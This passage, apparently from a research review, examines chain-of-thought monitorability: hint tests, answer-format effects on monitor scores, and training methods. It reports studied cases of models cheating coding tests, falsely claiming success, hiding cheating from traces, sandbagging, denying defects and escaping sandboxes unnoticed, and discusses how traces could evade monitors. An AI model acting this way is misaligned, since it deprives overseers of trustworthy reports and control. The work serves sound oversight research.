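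To correct for this, they divided the agreement rate by the rate at which a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. A model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that is right 90% of the time both with and without a trace must give the same answer both ways on at least 80% of questions. With four options, it picks the same letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time, because it follows the content of the options. It therefore scores at least about 0.8/0.25 = 3.2.

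The corrected score therefore rises with accuracy almost automatically. Across models and tasks, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score ($R^2 = 0.74$), compared with 2.5% of the variation in the uncorrected score. More accurate models may depend less on their traces, but this score can't establish that.

Zaman and Srivastava object to hint tests because a trace is a summary and may leave things out, which is a different objection. They sampled many traces per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, at least one of 16 traces from a small Gemma model mentioned it nearly 90% of the time. But if each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent samples would give 89%. The result shows that the model can disclose the hint, but it doesn't show that any particular trace that omitted it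 was an honest summary. For hints in metadata or black squares, sampling more traces made little difference.

Disclosure rates from multiple choice don't carry over to free text, for three reasons. First, a letter either switches or doesn't, while a hint such as "the client dislikes this plan" might change only the order or tone of a report. A test that counted only complete reversals would miss most of that influence. Second, free text has no unhinted options from which to estimate how often answers change by chance, so an experimenter would have to compare many replies written with and without the hint. Third, a long reply can itself disclose the hint, which a letter can't. The open-answer tests by METR and Zhang and colleagues avoid the option list, but their questions still have answers that a program can check.

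When answers are option letters, the answer alone can reveal a hint's influence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, planted authority hints in multiple-choice questions and gave a monitor the reasoning traces. On a small balanced set, the monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

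## What answer format means for monitoring a model's reasoning

An overseer may need only the option letter to find out whether a hint changed it. Most behaviour that developers worry about is harder to judge from the result. A program can pass its tests by cheating, and an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) can report success on a task it never did. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That evidence includes traces, which another language model, called a *monitor*, often reads.

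### Two reasons to expect an informative trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why reading a model's reasoning traces may work. On some tasks, a model can't reach the answer without writing its reasoning down (necessity), and models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to (propensity).

The argument that models must write out some of their reasoning rests on the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which is then fed back in as input. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through written text. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human language, so by default people can understand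 that text.

The architecture treats trace tokens and answer tokens the same way, so a long answer, such as a proof or a program, can contain much of the model's written reasoning. A single option letter has no room for reasoning, so all of it must be in the trace. When a problem is too hard to solve without written reasoning, an option letter therefore gives the strongest architectural reason to think that the trace contributed to the answer, although fewer problems are this hard when the model has options to choose from. With a long answer, the need for written reasoning implies only that some reasoning appears in the trace or the answer, so a monitor should read both.

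Relying on a model's need to write out its reasoning also has limits that don't depend on answer format. Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace can include some of the reasoning but omit the incriminating part, and that some harmful actions take little reasoning.

Propensity doesn't require the trace to drive the answer. In an example from the first section, a model wrote "I defer to the professor" and still answered 53 after an experimenter deleted the line. The line had no effect on the answer, but it correctly described what had happened, and a monitor could have used it. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues accordingly ask only whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, not whether the trace matches the model's internal process.

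A model's propensity to reason out loud can change. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty could make a model skip important steps, and that a model might stop thinking out loud if it learned that someone was monitoring it. Dhoot found that models usually wrote out the decoding of a hint they could have decoded silently, but this is reassuring only as long as models keep doing it.

### How multiple choice inflates a monitorability score

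Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and so does one that flags every real case but also flags three quarters of the others.

Planted hints make TPR harder to measure, because nobody can see which answers the hint caused. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model guesses blindly on a four-option question. With a hint, it copies the hinted letter 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it gives the hinted letter in 85% of runs, compared with 25% without the hint. The experimenter can infer only that the hint caused the answer in at least 60% of runs. A monitor therefore gets the maximum TPR score if it flags 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers, even though the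 hint actually caused 80/85, or 94%, of them.

How much the score forgives depends on the number of options. If a monitor flags a share $f$ of the answers that the hint caused, never flags a lucky guess, and there are $n$ options, its TPR comes out as

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{f}{1 - 1/n}\right)$$

Full marks therefore require catching half of the hint-caused answers on a true/false question, three quarters on a question with four options, and nearly all of them when the answer can be any number. Traces of the same quality can look better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. Guan and colleagues recommend testing on problems where the model would rarely give the target answer without the hint, such as open-ended ones.

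Guan and colleagues also use hard-to-guess answers to test whether a trace shows the steps of a solution. They rewrote physics problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in an open format. Experts listed every known route to each answer and dropped questions whose answers a model could easily guess. One problem gives a muon's lifetime and the distance it travels, and asks for its speed. It has three listed routes, including one through the Lorentz factor. Guan and colleagues reason that a model that gets the speed right almost certainly took a listed route, so a monitor should find that route in the trace. Mang and colleagues' results suggest that "almost certainly" is too strong, since a model can also remember a number or make an informed guess at it.

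### Code and agent actions as answers

With code, the equivalent of a lucky guess is a program that passes the tests without doing the job. Guan and colleagues gave models impossible coding tasks, such as ones with unachievable running times, so that a model could pass only by cheating, and asked monitors to detect it. Across this and similar tests of misbehaviour, a monitor with access to the reasoning trace caught most cases, and many of the apparent misses appeared on closer inspection to be labelling errors.

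The exception was a set of tasks where the tools failed or essential information was missing, and the model misbehaved by claiming success or hiding the failure. In these tasks, Guan and colleagues found real cases of misbehaviour that the trace did not reveal. Although a false report is free text, it takes only a sentence and no planning, so a model can produce it without writing anything first, just as it can with a hinted option letter.

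An agent's answer is a series of actions, usually with some reasoning before each one. The actions can also contain reasoning that a monitor can read, in code comments, notes or files. But across Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that saw only the reasoning traces. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Among the models compared on tasks without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative traces, but its answers were relatively informative on their own. More of its reasons may have ended up in the answer, although the comparison doesn't establish that. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which might read other OpenAI models' traces more easily.

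Monitoring actions alone has become less dependable with newer models. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that monitoring actions can work better when an escape takes many steps.

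### What reinforcement learning does to monitorability

Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs, for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. It tended to rise and fall with trace length. In o3's run, scores fell noticeably on three tests: hinted GPQA questions, hinted questions from a mathematics set called DAFT, and a test of whether a model underperforms on purpose.

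Multiple choice may not explain the declines on these three tests, though all three use it. Guan and colleagues also presented hinted AIME questions as multiple choice, and they did not single out that test for a decline. They attribute the GPQA and DAFT declines to shorter traces on those questions. On the third test, the model had almost stopped underperforming, which left little for the score to measure.

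Smaller experiments show that the training tasks affect monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used GRPO to train two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following tasks. The reward covered only accuracy and layout. They measured monitorability mainly with planted hints. In the first 300 steps, the score rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, 0.11 with mathematics or code, and 0.06 with science. Over the next 500 steps, the score in the mathematics runs fell by 0.04 from its peak.

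In instruction-following tasks, the answer is typically free text that has to meet stated requirements. Training on these tasks scored highest, even though a long reply leaves more room to reason outside the trace. But the tasks differ in subject and grading as well as format, so format may not explain the result. Xiong and colleagues suggest that practice at meeting strict constraints helped. Adding these tasks at the end of training also worked. The larger model's peak score was 0.542 after mixed training without them and 0.639 when 600 steps of instruction-following came afterwards.

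They conclude that the gains don't come from a stronger causal reliance on the trace, because models with higher monitorability paid less attention to the trace and more to the prompt while writing the answer. But attention weights are weak evidence of causation. When they swapped the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match, the larger model's reliance on the trace rose and fell with its monitorability on most tasks. For the smaller model, reliance and monitorability matched well in mathematics and less consistently elsewhere.

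The necessity argument applies to the difficulty of the behaviour the monitor is looking for, not the difficulty of the question. One result seems to contradict the argument, because monitorability was lower on harder test questions, and training on hard questions produced an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. But in a hint test, the trace has to reveal the use of the hint, and copying a hint is easy however hard the question is. Copying also helps more when the model can't solve the problem.

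Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability when they allowed longer responses during training (0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192). Guan and colleagues found that longer traces were more monitorable, but they varied how long models think after training, so both results can be true.

### Frontier models need the trace less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks two proxies for monitorability. The first is how capable a model is without a trace, which bears on necessity. The second is trace control, or how well a model can shape the content of its trace when instructed to. A model with good control could override its propensity to write down its reasons.

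OpenAI examined four influences on these quantities:

- Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity on ordinary text, improved reasoning without a trace.
- Some changes of architecture did the same.
- Reinforcement learning could increase trace control.
- Training on text that other models had generated could also increase it.

It calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

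A plausible reason for the first effect is that human text often states results without the working. To predict the "47" in "the total is 47" well, a model has to work out the total internally. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity are more capable without a reasoning trace after later training. This evidence is correlational and doesn't isolate perplexity as the cause, because larger models trained on more data tend to improve in both respects.

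A model's architecture can weaken the necessity argument more directly. A looped transformer, for example, runs a token through the same layers several times before writing the next one, so it can perform more steps between tokens. The post cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is built this way.

In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models. The AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem, so some of its problems may no longer require written reasoning, even though their answers are hard to guess. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they expected.

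The evidence on trace control is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their traces, and that more post-training reduced it further. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. AISI tested only models that were told to leave specified content out of a trace. It found that recent models do this better than earlier ones but rarely manage it over tens of thousands of words. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that better control didn't always go with worse monitorability. The relationship changed with the kind of control and the kind of monitoring test.

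OpenAI's summary does not break its findings down by answer format, and AISI's 40-minute figure covers only mathematics. Xiong and colleagues come closest to a result on format, with a side observation that a model's monitorability in science, code and general knowledge rose and fell together, but its monitorability in mathematics followed less closely. They think this is probably because many of the mathematics questions had open answers, though the hints also differed.

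### Rewarding traces that carry information about the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to strengthen the link between trace and output directly, in a separate stage after ordinary training. They sample $n$ rollouts for a question $q$ and compare how likely each output $o_i$ is after its own trace $z_i$ with how likely it is, on average, after all the traces in the group:

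$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid q, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid q, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The formula estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace helps predict the output beyond what the question does. It needs no monitor or labels. This reward compares whole traces, while Yu and colleagues' causal-importance reward compares points within one trace.

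Suppose that three of four traces for the counting problem end at 47 and one omits the overlap and ends at 53. Each answer is one token, with a probability of 0.9 after a trace that leads to it and 0.02 after one that doesn't. The answer 53 gets a reward of log(0.9/0.24) = 1.32, and each 47 gets log(0.9/0.68) = 0.28. The mistaken trace gets the highest reward because it is the most distinctive. If all four traces lead to 47, every reward is zero, even if the model needed every line of its reasoning to reach the answer.

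Two features of the method limit such effects. It treats all rewards above the group's 75th percentile as equal, which concentrates training on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by inventing a code in which an innocent-looking phrase means a particular answer.

The formula implies problems with both very short and very long answers. A four-option letter can carry at most two bits of information, and none if the model always picks the same letter. With long answers, the reward reaches its maximum too easily. If each of 300 tokens is only 2% more likely after its own trace than after the others, the whole answer is about 380 times as likely, which earns almost the maximum reward. A writing style shared by the trace and the answer could produce that difference. Anwar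 and colleagues did not compare formats, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

They tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model whose traces had been shortened by a length penalty. A judge rated how understandable the traces were and how much of the necessary reasoning they contained, two criteria from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Training on multiple-choice questions from GPQA recovered 56% of the lost score on other GPQA questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple choice, and 24% on AIME, where the answers are numbers. The smaller recovery on AIME may be due to the different answer format, or just to the different subject.

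Another model had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests without solving the task, and to keep this out of its trace:

| | Before | Reward alone | Reward with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that work | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that a monitor flags | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that it flags wrongly | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

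With the reward alone, more than two thirds of the programs neither cheated nor worked. With the constraint, nearly half worked, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. The improvement came mainly from the model switching to the kind of traces that had led to correct code all along.

In the third case, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

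The evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces is weaker. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by at least ten points. On GPQA, 37.4% of the shortened traces contained such a passage before the new training and at most 41.9% did afterwards, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Even among the original GPT-OSS-120B's unshortened traces, only 41.9% contained one. Some of the other traces may have shifted the answer in many small steps, which this test would miss.

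Researchers had deliberately damaged all three models, and Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports gains from other training methods in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor tested, but also sizeable declines on some individual tasks.

### Choices for a training team

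A team that wants informative traces can change the questions, reward the traces, or do neither:

| Choice | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop guessable questions | Fewer flawed traces earn reward | The model may still answer without a trace |
| Drop questions the model can answer at once | The model has to write something to succeed | The selection goes out of date as the model improves |
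| Remove the options | Less guessing and elimination | Some questions stop making sense, and grading gets harder |
| Reward reliance or information | Acts on the link between trace and answer | Can reward traces that are wrong or hard to read |
| Leave the trace unrewarded | No incentive to make the trace look good | Nothing preserves the trace once the model stops needing it |

For monitoring, whether the model needs its trace to answer matters more than the guessing rate, so a team could keep testing during training whether it can answer without one. Selecting ever harder questions can reduce the benefit, however, as Xiong and colleagues' models gained least in monitorability from the hardest questions, perhaps because the models so rarely earned a reward on them. In agent training, the equivalent of removing the answer options is closing loopholes that let a model pass the tests without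 doing the task. Korbak and colleagues note that if developers keep using traces to find and fix such loopholes, then over many training runs they may inadvertently favour models whose traces don't reveal them.

Changing the questions puts no direct pressure on what the trace says, so a team can do this and also leave the trace unrewarded. Shortening traces to save money does put pressure on them, and results from Guan and colleagues and from Anwar and colleagues suggest that this makes monitoring less effective. Guan and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to run a smaller model for longer. It can match a larger model that thinks briefly, and its traces are more informative, but it uses more computation in total.

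### Whether to train on the trace at all

The main argument against rewarding good-looking reasoning is that it teaches a model to make its reasoning look good. If a monitor's objections lower the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving or by no longer mentioning it. Guan and colleagues tested the extreme case by rewarding a model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces became very short, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word. A narrower penalty, for mentioning three particular topics, reduced monitorability on only one of 13 tests. This result is somewhat reassuring about small accidents in training, but a team that runs few tests could miss the damage.

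Leaving the trace unrewarded doesn't fully protect it. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training answers to score well with a grader can change the trace too. Korbak and colleagues also mention that if raters see the traces, their preferences can influence later reward models. Free-text answers seem more exposed to this than letters or numbers, because a grader judges how they read.

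The argument for supervising the reasoning is that if frontier models need their traces less every year, they may stop relying on them even if developers leave the traces alone. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that such supervision could make models substantially safer, and they advise against committing to preserve traces in their present form regardless of the drawbacks. Anwar and colleagues go further and propose a dedicated training stage for monitorability. Their reward uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade, but they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its traces.

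If a monitor's verdicts were part of the reward, a clean report from that monitor is poor evidence, because training has selected for clean reports. A team that trains on reasoning traces therefore needs monitors and tests that played no part in the training, as well as cases where it already knows what the model did.
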